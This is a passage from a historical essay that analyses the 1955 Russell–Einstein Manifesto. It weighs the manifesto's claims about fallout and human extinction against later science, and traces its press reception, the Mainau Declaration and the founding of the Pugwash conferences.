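Russell was blunter in *A statement on nuclear weapons* (Russell, 1955), the press release he issued with the manifesto. He wrote of a "very real danger" that dust and rain from radioactive clouds would exterminate the human race. A reporter in a hurry could easily have taken that as the signatories' wording.

### The gloomiest experts

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto gives no calculation to support its claim of universal death. It relies instead on experts it does not name, stating that the best authorities are "unanimous", that experts' views do not seem to depend on their politics, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy".

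In his radio talk, Russell had named three men who gave such warnings. Sir John Slessor, a former head of the Royal Air Force, had said that a world war would be "general suicide". Sir Philip Joubert, a retired air chief marshal, thought the human race must abandon war as an instrument of policy or accept the possibility of "total destruction". Lord Adrian had warned of a level of radioactivity that nobody could tolerate or escape. Slessor and Joubert were airmen and Adrian was a physiologist who studied nerves, so they were not obvious authorities on how far fallout would travel.

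*Man's Peril* describes a sheet on which Edith Russell had copied out quotations for the talk. One came from Otto Frisch, whose 1940 calculations had helped persuade the British that a bomb was feasible. Frisch wrote that a major war with many hydrogen bombs might contaminate the atmosphere until it became "harmful to living organisms". He knew more nuclear physics than the other three and made the mildest claim, and Russell did not use his quotation.

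Russell's sample was also skewed, because he sought out eminent people who shared his fear, and people who are not worried about a danger seldom make speeches about it. Lewis Strauss, who had access to secret American data, was publicly cheerful about fallout, but as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission he had a strong incentive to be. Russell later gave up part of the claim. In 1961 he complained that published estimates of the genetic damage from nuclear tests had varied with the politics of the people who made them.

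### Dread, despair, threat and guilt

Dread is fear of a great future harm that would affect both the speaker and the audience. Unlike someone in despair, a person who feels dread still thinks the harm might be avoided. A person who makes a threat has some control over the harm and uses that control to get their way, while guilt concerns a past wrong. If a car is heading for a cliff, a passenger who shouts at the driver to brake feels dread, and one who has closed his eyes because he sees no hope feels despair. The driver would be making a threat if he refused to brake until the passengers paid him. A passenger who suggested the road and now blames herself feels guilt.

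The manifesto is a clear case of dread. The signatories write that everyone is equally in peril and that "if the peril is understood, there is hope". Even in their most frightening passage, they acknowledge that nobody can say the worst results are certain. Dawsey finds "an astounding optimism" in the promise of Paradise only ten years after the Second World War. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* describes the radio talk as gloomy with "a guarded optimism", which fits the manifesto better than Dawsey's phrase. Russell promised happiness, knowledge and wisdom only "if we choose", and he plainly wasn't sure that people would.

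Only the manifesto's last sentence sounds anything like a threat. Russell switches from what lies before "us" to telling readers that if they cannot forget their quarrels, "there lies before you the risk of universal death." The "you" makes him sound like a preacher. But the signatories had no bombs, could not start or stop a war, and would have died with everyone else. Russell's talk of "frightening Russia" in 1947 did involve a threat, backed by American bombs.

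The signatories express no guilt in the manifesto. They do not mention that one of them had written to Roosevelt about uranium in 1939, or that another had worked on the Manhattan Project. They mention Hiroshima twice, both times to show how much more powerful the new bombs were, and do not say whether the United States should have bombed it. Russell did not think the scientists had much to confess. In 1961 he wrote that Western physicists could not "be blamed for thinking the work urgent and necessary" while Germany might be building a bomb, and he added, "Even Einstein favoured it." A confession would also have been hard for the group to sign, because Einstein's regret was personal and an apology for the American bomb would have broken their promise to favour neither side.

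The Nobel laureates who signed the Mainau Declaration six days later came closer to expressing guilt, though they admitted no wrong. They began by saying that they had happily given their lives to science and were alarmed to see it provide "the means of self-destruction".

### The argument in steps

Taken out of its rhetoric, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments will certainly use nuclear weapons in any future world war.
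2. The use of these weapons threatens the continued existence of mankind.
3. Agreements to ban them would not hold once a war had begun.
4. Therefore governments must give up war itself.

The word "certainly" is too strong in the first step, and scientists who agreed with Russell soon weakened it. In August 1955 Russell took a similar resolution to a London conference whose delegates included Soviet scientists. He proposed the words "will certainly be employed", but the conference adopted "may be used". The 1958 Vienna Declaration, which members of the Pugwash movement approved with one abstention, calls the use of atomic weapons "likely" in a major war, because leaders facing defeat would find them almost irresistible. That is a good reason, and "likely" is enough for the argument, since governments have nearly as strong a reason to avoid a world war that would probably become nuclear as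 one that certainly would.

The claim that bans would collapse has a sound technical basis. The Vienna signatories pointed out that nobody can destroy the knowledge of how to make the weapons, and estimated that a major industrial country would need less than a year to start accumulating them again. Each side would suspect the other of having already started. But the Russell–Einstein Manifesto treated the collapse as certain, and the Second World War offers a counterexample. Germany and Britain both had large stocks of poison gas, which a 1925 treaty forbade them to use. Fear of retaliation probably restrained them more than the treaty did, but even in a desperate war neither used gas on the battlefield against the other.

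If governments at war would break a promise not to build hydrogen bombs, it is hard to see why they would keep a promise not to go to war. Russell's answer was world government, but he left it out of the manifesto. Without it, the manifesto shows that giving up war would be enough to save mankind, but not how governments could be trusted to give it up.

The manifesto's conclusion that governments must give up war altogether is also broader than its premises. At most, the premises show that governments must avoid a world war, or any war that might grow into one. The broader conclusion follows only if no government can safely assume that a small war will stay small.

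### 2,500 Hiroshimas

The manifesto states "on very good authority" that a bomb could now be 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. *Man's Peril* connects the number with Ralph Lapp, an American physicist who had said in May 1954 that there was little to gain from making a bomb larger than 50 megatons, or 2,500 Hiroshimas. Lapp assumed that the Hiroshima bomb had the force of 20,000 tons of TNT. The usual modern estimate is about 15,000 tons, which would make 2,500 Hiroshimas 37.5 megatons.

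Both figures were well beyond any existing bomb. Bravo, the largest test so far, had yielded 15 megatons, and the Soviet Union had not yet tested a bomb of even one megaton. The forecast came true on 30 October 1961, when the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons over the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Its designers had planned for 100 megatons but halved the yield by leaving out a uranium layer. No country has tested a larger bomb since. The figure in Russell's radio talk, 25,000 Hiroshimas, would have meant about 500 megatons, far more than any bomb ever built.

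Lapp was right about diminishing returns, because the distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows only with the cube root of the bomb's energy. A bomb 2,500 times as powerful reaches about 13.6 times as far and covers about 184 times the area. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed over four square miles, so by this rough scaling the larger bomb would destroy about 800 square miles, more than the area of Greater London. This supports the signatories' statement that one bomb could obliterate the largest cities. Their claim of universal death depended on fallout, since blast could never reach everyone.

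### What fallout could do

In February 1955 the US Atomic Energy Commission disclosed that the Bravo test had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that people there might have had to leave or take shelter to survive. The signatories could therefore say confidently that one bomb could kill people far beyond the city it hit.

Fallout like Bravo's could not have reached everybody. The earth's land surface is about 57 million square miles, so covering it once at Bravo's rate would take some 8,000 bombs of 15 megatons, or 120,000 megatons in all. The American stockpile at its most powerful, in 1960, held about 20,000 megatons. An attacker could still do terrible damage with much less, because people live close together and most of them live in the Northern Hemisphere.

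The finer particles travel round the world, and the signatories were right that no one knew how widely the dust might spread. However, fallout loses radioactivity as it travels. By a standard rule of thumb, its radioactivity drops to a tenth for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. A level of 1,000 units after one hour falls to about 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. Particles that reach the upper atmosphere can stay there for months or years, so most of their radioactivity has gone before they land. What remains can still cause cancer and genetic damage over a wide area, but it kills far fewer people than fresh fallout.

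Estimates from the next few years also predicted death on an unprecedented scale, but far short of the whole human race, which numbered about 2.7 billion in 1955. In 1956 General James Gavin, the US Army's head of research, told a Senate subcommittee that an all-out American attack on the Soviet Union would kill several hundred million people, mostly on the Soviet side or in Western Europe, depending on the wind. The Vienna Declaration predicted "many millions of deaths" from radiation across belligerent and neutral countries.

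Russell himself soon seemed less certain of universal death. His draft for the London conference of August 1955 described nuclear weapons as a threat to civilized life "and possibly even" to mankind, a weaker claim than the manifesto he had released less than a month before. The final version mentions only "immeasurable suffering and destruction". He said the changes came from talks with the Soviet scientists, who may have had political reasons for wanting them. In 1961 he wrote that fallout "tends not to cross the Equator", and joked bitterly that the South African government might inherit the world. He still thought nuclear war might end the species, but he listed that as one possibility alongside scattered bands of plunderers and harsh dictatorships that rationed everything.

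### Soot, cold and famine

Scientists now expect most of the deaths in a large nuclear war to come from hunger. In the early 1980s several groups realized that burning cities would produce enormous amounts of black smoke. Sunlight heats the soot and lifts it into the stratosphere, where it stays for years because no rain can wash it out. The soot blocks sunlight, so the ground cools, the growing season shortens and harvests fail, even in countries that were not bombed. Carl Sagan and his colleagues made the idea famous in 1983 as "nuclear winter". The manifesto does not mention it because no one had thought of it yet.

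Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the best-known estimate of deaths from nuclear war in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022. They used a climate model to work out how six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, would affect temperature, rain and sunlight. They fed the results into models of crops and fisheries, then calculated how many people each country could still feed. They estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people and a war between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. In the second case the explosions would kill about 360 million, so more than nine in ten of the deaths would come from famine.

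These estimates depend on strong assumptions. Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade in food would stop and that farmers would not switch to hardier crops. They also took the amount of soot as given, which is the most disputed step. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a fire after a small war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would reach the stratosphere than earlier studies had assumed. The amount depends on how much there is to burn in a modern city and whether the fires merge into a firestorm strong enough to push the smoke that high.

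In 2025 the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a review of each stage from the choice of targets to the effects on society. The committee found large gaps in knowledge at nearly every stage, especially about fires and smoke. It recommended that research groups compare their models systematically, and did not make its own estimate of the death toll. The United Nations has also appointed an independent panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, its first such study since the 1980s, which is due in 2027.

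Dylan Spaulding's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2025) cites less extreme findings. One study predicted that even a limited war between India and Pakistan could cut China's agricultural output by up to 21 per cent over four years. Another showed that an attack on American missile silos could spread fallout over most of the continental United States. Either event would be a catastrophe, but most of humanity would survive.

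Present science therefore supports the fear of mass death much better than the fear of extinction. Even in the worst case that Xia and colleagues modelled, more than a billion people would still have food, and countries such as Australia and New Zealand would be fairly well placed to feed themselves. Extinction would require something more, such as a collapse so complete that the survivors died out over the following generations. Nobody can rule that out, but it has not been shown to be likely. "Might quite possibly" was fair in 1955, when the range of fallout was unknown. Today it overstates the chance of extinction but is too weak for mass death, because a full-scale war would almost certainly kill hundreds of millions of people.

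For most purposes this does not damage the argument, since the prospect of 5 billion deaths is reason enough to avoid a world war. It matters more when people compare nuclear war with defeat. Some anti-Communists said they would rather see the human race die than live under Communism. Russell replied that tyrannies have always ended or improved in time, and that "while men continue to exist, improvement is possible". That reply is powerful if war means extinction, but if a billion people would survive, they too could hope for improvement, and Russell would have to argue about how many deaths are worth accepting to avoid a tyranny.

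### Deterrence

Winston Churchill gave the classic statement of the opposing view on 1 March 1955, four months before the manifesto, when he defended Britain's decision to build a hydrogen bomb. He told the House of Commons that once each side could destroy the other, neither would dare to attack, and "safety will be the sturdy child of terror". Einstein had privately taken some comfort from the same idea, as had two of Russell's authorities. Slessor called the bombs "a reason for real hope and encouragement", and Joubert thought the hydrogen bomb might bring lasting peace.

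Churchill accepted the physical claim and relied on it, because the more terrible a war would be, the better deterrence should work. But he disagreed with Russell about what frightened governments do. Russell thought fear made them irrational. Russell once owned a donkey whose shed caught fire, and several strong men had to drag it out because it was too terrified to move. He believed the great powers were behaving much like the donkey when they answered each other's weapons by building more.

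The Mainau Declaration did not deny that fear was keeping the peace for the moment, but it called it a delusion to expect that fear would do so in the long run. One good reason to agree is that deterrence only works on leaders who want to survive. Churchill admitted that it would not stop lunatics or dictators in the mood of Hitler in his last days. Russell later used the same example, writing that Hitler at the end would have preferred "the end of man" to surrender.

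The other reason is that war could start by accident. Russell wrote in 1961 that American radar operators had mistaken flights of birds, and once the moon, for Soviet missiles, and that bombers had taken off before anyone noticed the error. He argued that a small chance of war in any month becomes almost a certainty if the danger lasts long enough. This is true if the monthly chance does not fall. With a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one war in seventy years is about 50 per cent.

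Seventy years have passed since the manifesto without a nuclear war. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of that would have been only about 3 per cent, so the risk was probably lower than Russell feared. Deterrence and luck may both have helped. Churchill's argument for deterrence has held up better so far than Russell expected, but deterrence has to keep working for as long as the weapons exist.

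### Limited war and the abolition of war

A critic could accept everything the signatories said about world war and still think governments could fight smaller wars safely. The United States had fought in Korea for three years without using a nuclear weapon, and that war had ended only two years before the manifesto. Joubert even saw a tactical role for hydrogen bombs, though Slessor thought a war in which either side used them could not stay limited.

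The Vienna signatories answered that local wars had grown into major ones in the past, and that this risk was too great to accept once weapons of mass destruction existed. Later events lend more support to the critic. Spaulding counts nine nuclear-armed states and points out that all of them took part in armed conflict in the year to July 2025, either directly or by supporting someone else's war. India and Pakistan fought each other, yet none of the nine used a nuclear weapon. Small wars can stay small, so the case for giving up all war is weaker than the signatories suggested, though it is much stronger for wars between nuclear powers, because a single failure to keep one limited could kill more people than all the limited wars put together.

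Many people also thought war could not be abolished because fighting is part of human nature. Russell replied that Sweden had not been at war since 1814, and that the Swedes he knew did not seem to suffer from the lack of it. People had once defended duelling as natural too, and it had died out. The law restrains individuals who are inclined to murder, and he thought it could restrain nations as well.

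But states could suppress duelling because they had courts and police, and there is no world police force to arrest a government. Russell knew this, and wrote that nations would need "political machinery for settling disputes". In his radio talk he had admitted that a country that announced it would never fight would be at the mercy of its enemies, and he had suggested that neutral countries help both sides to step back together, like the friends of two duellists. He left both points out of the manifesto. Its case for hope is therefore incomplete, because if bans on weapons are bound to fail and war is impossible to abolish, the same premises lead to despair.

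### Russell's earlier mistake

Russell had much better evidence for his 1955 warning than for his failed forecast of 1936, which critics could also hold against him. In the 1930s forecasters extrapolated from a few small raids to fleets of bombers that had never fought a major war. By 1955 the United States had exploded a hydrogen bomb and measured its effects. The Allied air forces dropped about 2.7 million tons of bombs on Europe in all of the Second World War, and the Bravo test released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT in one explosion. Cities that recovered from years of ordinary bombing would not have recovered in the same way from an explosion of that size.

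Russell's earlier mistake also shows that exaggerating a danger can do harm. In 1941 he admitted that he had overestimated the bombing and underestimated the "appalling suffering" of life under German occupation. Because he expected war to destroy everything and thought occupation would be less terrible than it was, he had advised people not to resist the Nazis by force. His record is a reason to be wary when he moves beyond the destruction of cities, which the Bikini tests made easy to predict, and warns of the death of everyone on earth, which no test could measure.

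## How the manifesto was received

Russell feared that the manifesto's release, on Saturday 9 July 1955, would be a "damp squib". But reporters filled the largest room at Caxton Hall in Westminster, and the story made the front page in New York and reached newspapers as far away as Australia. The governments that the signatories most wanted to persuade said very little.

### Caxton Hall

The organizers invited reporters to the press conference without telling them what to expect. They booked a small room, then a larger one as interest grew, and ended up in the largest, according to Rotblat's 1962 account, which Pugwash's *Audio* quotes alongside a recording of the first half-hour. Rotblat was staying with friends in Bray, a village in Ireland, that week when he found a message telling him to report to the police. Russell wanted him to ring, and the police station had the village's only telephone.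 Rotblat recalls in Physics Today that Russell asked him to chair the press conference because reporters might ask technical questions about the hydrogen bomb, and no other signatory had worked on the Manhattan Project.

According to Blitz, Russell had lectured on world government in the same building almost exactly forty years before, at a conference on 8 and 9 July 1915. He read out the manifesto and the names of its signatories, explained how it had come about, and took questions. In his *Autobiography* he remembers a good deal of scepticism and indifference at the start, and "some out and out hostility". The story of Einstein's letter, waiting in Paris on the day Einstein died, impressed the journalists, and most of them grew sympathetic over the next two and a half hours. The exception was an American who thought one of Russell's answers had insulted the United States.

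Russell was more open about Joliot-Curie's politics than about the scientists who had turned him down. Time quotes him as saying that he had particularly appreciated Joliot-Curie's letter because the Frenchman was "a noted Communist" and Russell wanted to unite men of science. "None of the answers I have received were unsympathetic," he told the reporters. The historian Andrew Bone, in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, compares this statement with Russell's correspondence and finds that three of the scientists who refused had objected to Communists. Russell may have meant that the scientists shared his fear of war, but reporters would have gathered that nobody had raised a serious objection.

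In 2001 Rotblat wrote that Russell handled the questions "masterfully" and soon won over the audience with his witty replies. But Rotblat was Russell's friend, had sat beside him, and was writing 46 years later. Russell's memoir gives much the same account, but he wasn't neutral either. Newspaper reports from the following days are better evidence.

Audio Masterworks issued the recording as an album, *Notice to the World*, whose subtitle included the phrase "world peace or universal death!" This was stronger than the manifesto's own wording, which referred only to "the risk of universal death".

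### What the newspapers put first

*Nine Noted Scientists Urge War Ban* (Whitney, 1955) reported the manifesto on the front page of the *New York Times* on 10 July. The headline put the remedy, a ban on war, above the lines that mentioned Einstein and the "nuclear peril". The newspaper's editorial the next day also concentrated on the remedy, which it said was an agreement not to go to war. It praised the signatories' "global patriotism" and called a world war suicide for attackers and defenders alike. It said Russell deserved thanks only "to the degree that he has waked us up", and possibly woken the Communists too.

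Australian coverage focused on Einstein. A newspaper page in the archive of the National Library of Australia has two reports from London, one headlined "Response to Einstein's Plea" and a longer one headlined "H-Bomb War Might End Human Race". The first, from Reuters, said that scientists from all over the world would meet in London in August to answer the late Albert Einstein's "death bed plea". This was not quite right on either count. Einstein signed the manifesto on 11 April, before his final illness took him to hospital, and the plans for August must have been older than the manifesto, because nobody could have organized an international conference in three and a half weeks. But a "death bed plea" made a better story than the manifesto's actual origin, a radio talk that Russell had given and then adapted.

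The National Guardian, a left-wing New York weekly, put the manifesto on its front page on 18 July under the headline "For an end to all wars". The article began with Russell, named Einstein as the first to sign, and then went straight to the remedy, explaining that a ban on nuclear weapons would ease tension but was not the answer. The paper had its own reasons to care about the Cold War, since the lead story on the same page reported that a court had upheld the deportation of its editor, Cedric Belfrage, whom the authorities accused of having been a Communist in the 1930s.

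*Time* was the least respectful. It introduced "Britain's philosophizing Bertrand Russell" and his "end-of-the-world radio speeches", and described Joliot-Curie's first letter to him as glowing fan mail. It identified Joliot-Curie as a Communist before explaining the danger the manifesto warned of.

None of these headlines mentions the 1939 letter, but headlines have little room for history. The omission is more telling in the *National Guardian*'s front-page item, which mentions that Infeld wrote *The Evolution of Physics* with Einstein but not that Einstein had once urged a president to look into atomic bombs. That report presents Einstein as a great scientist who died warning the world.

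Early reports undercounted the eleven signatories. The *New York Times* counted nine, as did the *National Guardian*, which listed Russell and eight scientists. A British minister spoke of seven. The *National Guardian*'s list leaves out Born, whom Russell had omitted by mistake, and Pauling, whose name probably reached Russell too late for the press conference.

Rotblat was right that the manifesto received wide coverage, much of it favourable, but he exaggerated how far it won over the press. The *New York Times* was sympathetic but reserved, and *Time* was amused. Rotblat also remembered hundreds of letters and cables of support, which show that the manifesto moved many people, though those who thought Russell foolish were less likely to write to him.

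### London, Washington and Moscow

Russell chose a very good week to release the manifesto, whose resolution urged governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes. The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France were to meet in Geneva from 18 to 23 July, their first summit since 1945.

The British government had to respond first because a Labour MP, Arthur Henderson, raised the subject in the House of Commons on the Monday. Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1955 vol 543 cc1575-7* (1955) shows that he mainly wanted to know whether Britain would support an American proposal for the United Nations to collect scientific information on radiation, and that he cited the manifesto to show how serious the matter was. Robin Turton, for the Foreign Office, replied that his colleague had "noted" the statement. He said the government was well aware of the terrible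 consequences of nuclear war and had made sure the British public understood them, adding, "Unfortunately, that has not always been the case behind the Iron Curtain."

Turton's answer was clever. He agreed that the danger was real, which committed him to nothing, and ignored the proposed remedy. He also used a statement carefully worded to favour neither side as an argument against the Soviet Union.

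Eight days later, with the summit under way, another Labour MP asked whether the government would take adequate precautions to protect people in other countries from radioactive dust when Britain exploded its own hydrogen bomb, and whether it would make a statement. R. A. Butler, answering for the absent prime minister, replied "Yes, Sir" to the first part and "No, Sir" to the second (Hansard, *HC Deb 19 July 1955 vol 544 cc204-6*, 1955). The MP objected that the scientists of the world did not share Butler's complacency. By then he could have been thinking of either the manifesto or the Mainau Declaration. Scientists' warnings had given the government's critics an authority to cite, but Butler did not have to address those warnings.

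The United States had proposed a study of radiation before the manifesto appeared, and British ministers answered a question about the proposal on 6 July. It led to a United Nations scientific committee in December. Such a study could establish how dangerous fallout was without anyone having to renounce war. At Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their military sites, but the Soviet leaders rejected the plan. He was trying to make a surprise attack harder. The signatories had mentioned their fear of such an attack, but nothing suggests that he got the idea from them.

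A direct American reply came in response to a later letter. In October Russell, Powell, the nutritionist Lord Boyd Orr and a trade union leader wrote to the four countries' foreign ministers, who were about to continue the Geneva talks, and referred to the manifesto. The talks failed, and John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote back blaming a belligerent speech by Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister. Russell had little respect for Dulles but told a colleague he felt "reluctantly compelled to agree".

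The manifesto's main claim was politically delicate in Moscow. The Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, had said in March 1954 that another world war would destroy world civilization, while his rivals insisted that it would destroy only capitalism. According to Bone, this apparent defeatism badly weakened Malenkov, who had to resign in February 1955, the month Russell first wrote to Einstein. Soviet scientists who signed a warning of "universal death" that spring would have been endorsing a view that had just helped bring Malenkov down. Russell attributed their refusal to suspicion of the West, but they also had reason to be careful at home.

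In August the Soviet government let a delegation of scientists attend the London conference. *Russian Scientists at London Conference* (The Press, 1955), a captioned photograph in a New Zealand newspaper, shows one of them shaking hands with Russell. According to the caption, the visitors promised that every Soviet scientist would support a campaign to abolish war, especially atomic war. No delegation could speak for every Soviet scientist, but these men could not have made such a promise abroad without official approval, so the government had apparently decided that Russell's campaign was worth encouraging.

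### The trouble with Joliot-Curie

That encouragement was the problem for many people in the West. Joliot-Curie was president of the World Peace Council, a pro-Soviet organization whose Stockholm Appeal of 1950 had called for an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons. The appeal contained no criticism of capitalism, and the council claimed that it had hundreds of millions of supporters, mostly in Communist countries. A ban without inspections would have suited the Soviet Union, which had fewer bombs and a larger army. Western readers had already seen a mild, humane statement about the bomb backed by Joliot-Curie, and many had concluded that it was propaganda.

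The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn told Russell in June that he hesitated to sign because "the eastern side" had misused peace resolutions for purposes that had little to do with peace. Harold Urey wrote that he did not mind Communists from Communist countries, but "I dislike Communists from the democratic countries." Urey later signed the Mainau Declaration, so he seems to have objected to the manifesto's other signatories more than to its message. Born had similar doubts about Joliot-Curie and Powell, and expressed them so strongly that Russell seems to have mistaken his acceptance for a refusal, which probably explains why Russell left him off the list.

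Joliot-Curie did influence the text. Bone shows that Russell added by hand to the first draft the paragraph welcoming an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, although he had opposed that policy for years. Russell admitted to Muller that he did so "to conciliate Communist opinion". After Joliot-Curie stepped in, Russell also dropped his plan for neutral countries to investigate the effects of nuclear war and called instead for a congress of scientists, which was closer to Joliot-Curie's first suggestion.

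The suspicion that the manifesto would help the Communist peace campaign was nevertheless mostly wrong. The World Peace Council wanted to ban the bomb as the first step toward peace, while the signatories said it was an illusion to expect such a ban to survive the outbreak of war. Anyone who accepted their argument had a reason to reject the Stockholm Appeal. Russell was also hard to mistake for a Communist. He had attacked the Soviet government since 1920 and had contributed to a series of anti-Communist booklets that the British Foreign Office subsidized.

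Russell was also willing to risk his reputation. When Boyd Orr warned him that autumn about speaking at a meeting of the British Peace Committee, an affiliate of Joliot-Curie's council, he answered that the Communists would be using him no more than he was using them. He thought they, more than anyone, needed to hear that a great war could not serve their interests. He gave the speech and told the audience that he was "definitely opposed to Communism".

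In July Russell asked Muller to recruit American scientists for the conference that the manifesto had proposed. Muller declined. He explained that Americans would be suspicious of anyone who attended a conference with delegates from Communist countries, and that the organizers would need people the government trusted, such as the physicist Arthur Compton. He did not think he was one of them. Muller had agreed to sign the manifesto alongside a Communist, but attending a conference with Communists could do an American scientist much more harm.

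### The Mainau Declaration

The Mainau Declaration tested how a similar appeal would fare without Communist signatories. Hahn and Born released it on 15 July from Mainau, an island in Lake Constance, during the annual meeting of Nobel laureates in nearby Lindau. Eighteen laureates signed it at first and 52 eventually did, compared with the nine laureates who signed the manifesto.

Some of the advice to keep Communists out came from Infeld, the only signatory of the manifesto from a Communist country. Born told Russell that Infeld had said in Berlin that it was of the greatest importance to have an appeal by Western scholars "not mixed with those who are known to be communists". Infeld presumably thought that Western governments would find such an appeal harder to dismiss. In a letter to the *Sunday Times*, Russell applauded the declaration but regretted the absence of Communists, because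 he and Einstein had wanted to show that scientists could agree across political lines. He signed it the following January and repeated the complaint.

The laureates' Mainau Declaration makes much the same argument as the manifesto but claims less. It warns that radioactivity could wipe out "whole peoples", including neutral ones, but does not say that it might kill everyone. That warning is closer than the manifesto's to what scientists now expect of a nuclear war. The declaration also says that nations must renounce force "as a final resort" or cease to exist.

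Drawing on the historian Lawrence Wittner's study of the movement against the bomb, Blitz writes that the Mainau Declaration had less impact than the manifesto because it lacked Einstein's name and had no Communist signatories. The comparison is fair if impact means lasting international consequences. The manifesto gave rise to an organization that still exists, whereas the laureates at Mainau did not ask scientists to do anything further. The comparison is less clear for West Germany. Hahn and Born were among the eighteen West German physicists who declared in 1957 that they would take no part in making or testing nuclear weapons, and that statement caused a far bigger political row there than the manifesto had. Laureates at Lindau have also reused the declaration's name twice, for warnings about climate change in 2015 and nuclear weapons in 2024.

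Blitz's explanation is harder to confirm than his comparison. Einstein's name certainly helped. The press emphasized it in 1955, and McMaster University says it amplified the manifesto's immediate impact. But the two statements differed in other ways that could also explain the result. The manifesto came out first, made a more frightening claim, and proposed a conference, which Russell spent much of the next two years trying to arrange. Hahn had a research organization to run. If Einstein had signed at Mainau instead, the declaration would probably have made more headlines, but someone would still have had to do the kind of organizing Russell did.

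### From London to Pugwash

According to Blitz, the London conference of 3–5 August 1955 was the first on nuclear war to attract scientists from both East and West. McMaster University calls it "very preliminary", and the congress that Russell wanted took place two years later.

Most of the delay was political. Russell insisted on a balance of Communists and non-Communists, and worked through Eric Burhop, the left-wing physicist who had helped him with Joliot-Curie. In November Burhop reported that the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and three colleagues would probably join an organizing committee. Nehru offered to host the conference in New Delhi, and the organizers sent out invitations. Then, in the autumn of 1956, Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal and the Soviet army crushed an uprising in Hungary, and Russell called off the conference. The Soviet Communist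 Party had meanwhile considered whether the independent-minded physicist Pyotr Kapitza might attend, and judged his attendance "inappropriate".

Within days of the press conference, Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist in Ohio, had offered to pay for a meeting. His letter to Russell began, "Your brilliant statement on nuclear warfare has made a dramatic world-wide impact." He proposed his house in Pugwash, the fishing village in Nova Scotia where he was born. The organizers did not take the offer seriously at first. According to *Pugwash and Russell's Legacy* (Lenz, 1996), they also turned down the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis's offer to pay for a meeting in Monaco. After the Indian plan collapsed, they cabled Eaton, who agreed at once.

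Twenty-two scientists met at Pugwash in July 1957. Seventeen came from countries outside the Communist bloc, including seven from the United States. The other five were three Soviets, a Pole and a Chinese. Russell was too ill to travel. Muller came after all, with Powell, Rotblat and Yukawa. So did Leo Szilard, who had driven to Long Island to see Einstein in 1939 and written most of that year's letter, and Mark Oliphant, who had pressed the Americans to read the British findings in 1941. The manifesto that called for the conference was almost the last thing Einstein signed.

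Rotblat thought the meeting was more likely than not to break up in disagreement. Instead the participants largely agreed about radiation, arms control and the duties of scientists, and decided to go on meeting. He credited this to their scientific training and their knowledge of one another's work, since about 70 per cent of them were physicists. Having no power to commit their governments may also have helped them agree.

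The scientists then chose a quieter method than Russell's. Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch sent British and American colleagues a questionnaire about three kinds of meeting: a large public gathering that would address resolutions to the world, a smaller conference to clarify scientists' own thinking, and a very small one aimed at influencing governments. Only a few wanted the public gathering, and the other two had about equal support. The sample was small, but the answers fit what had happened in 1955, when Lord Adrian shared Russell's fears but found the statement too eloquent to sign. Many scientists were willing to discuss the bomb with Soviet colleagues in private, but fewer wanted to tell the public about universal death.

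The Pugwash participants met in private but still attracted suspicion. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe Western critics calling them naive or Communist stooges. In 1960 a US Senate committee reported that the Soviets had misled the Western scientists. Eaton added to the suspicion by publicly praising the Soviet Union and accepting its Lenin Peace Prize.

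The Soviet government tried to use the conferences. In 1960 Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally invited Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed this because he knew it would discredit Pugwash in the West, and the committee refused. Afterwards Topchiev privately and warmly thanked him for defeating the proposal. If Rotblat's memory is accurate, Topchiev, a loyal Communist, valued Pugwash more as an independent channel than as a platform for Soviet policy.

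### The test ban and "new thinking"

The greatest achievement credited to the manifesto is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. McMaster University credits Pugwash with "a crucial role" in the negotiations. Wittner, writing for History News Network, says Rotblat and Pugwash laid the groundwork.

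Crediting the manifesto with the treaty requires showing that the manifesto led to Pugwash and that Pugwash influenced the treaty. The first claim is fairly secure, because Russell's appeal attracted Eaton's money and the participants traced their meeting to it. But the scientists at Pugwash used an agenda that Rotblat and Rabinowitch had drawn up independently of Russell. A similar meeting might have happened a little later without Russell, just as the United States might have begun uranium research without Einstein.

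The second step is weaker, because the best-known proposal to come out of Pugwash concerned underground tests, the part of the problem that the negotiators failed to solve. Pugwash certainly gave Soviet and American scientists a place to discuss how to detect secret tests. In 1962 some of them proposed sealed automatic stations that would reveal underground explosions by recording earth tremors, and the Soviet government took up the idea. But the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow as well, and the treaty left underground tests legal.

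Other pressures were strong. Wittner himself gives much of the credit to public protest against fallout, which pushed Eisenhower into suspending tests in 1958 and made Kennedy more willing to negotiate. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also frightened both governments. Kraft and Sachse note that the basic story of Pugwash's successes comes from its participants and from biographies of its leaders. Later scholars have supported parts of it. Kai-Henrik Barth, for example, considers the conferences an important source of ideas for the 1963 treaty. It seems safer to call the conferences "helpful" than "crucial".

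Kraft and Sachse say that the manifesto's signatories called for an end to nuclear tests, but no such demand appears in the text. In 1955 Russell was reluctant to press for a test ban because he wanted governments to give up war. The later test ban treaty spared people a great deal of fallout but did not remove any weapons.

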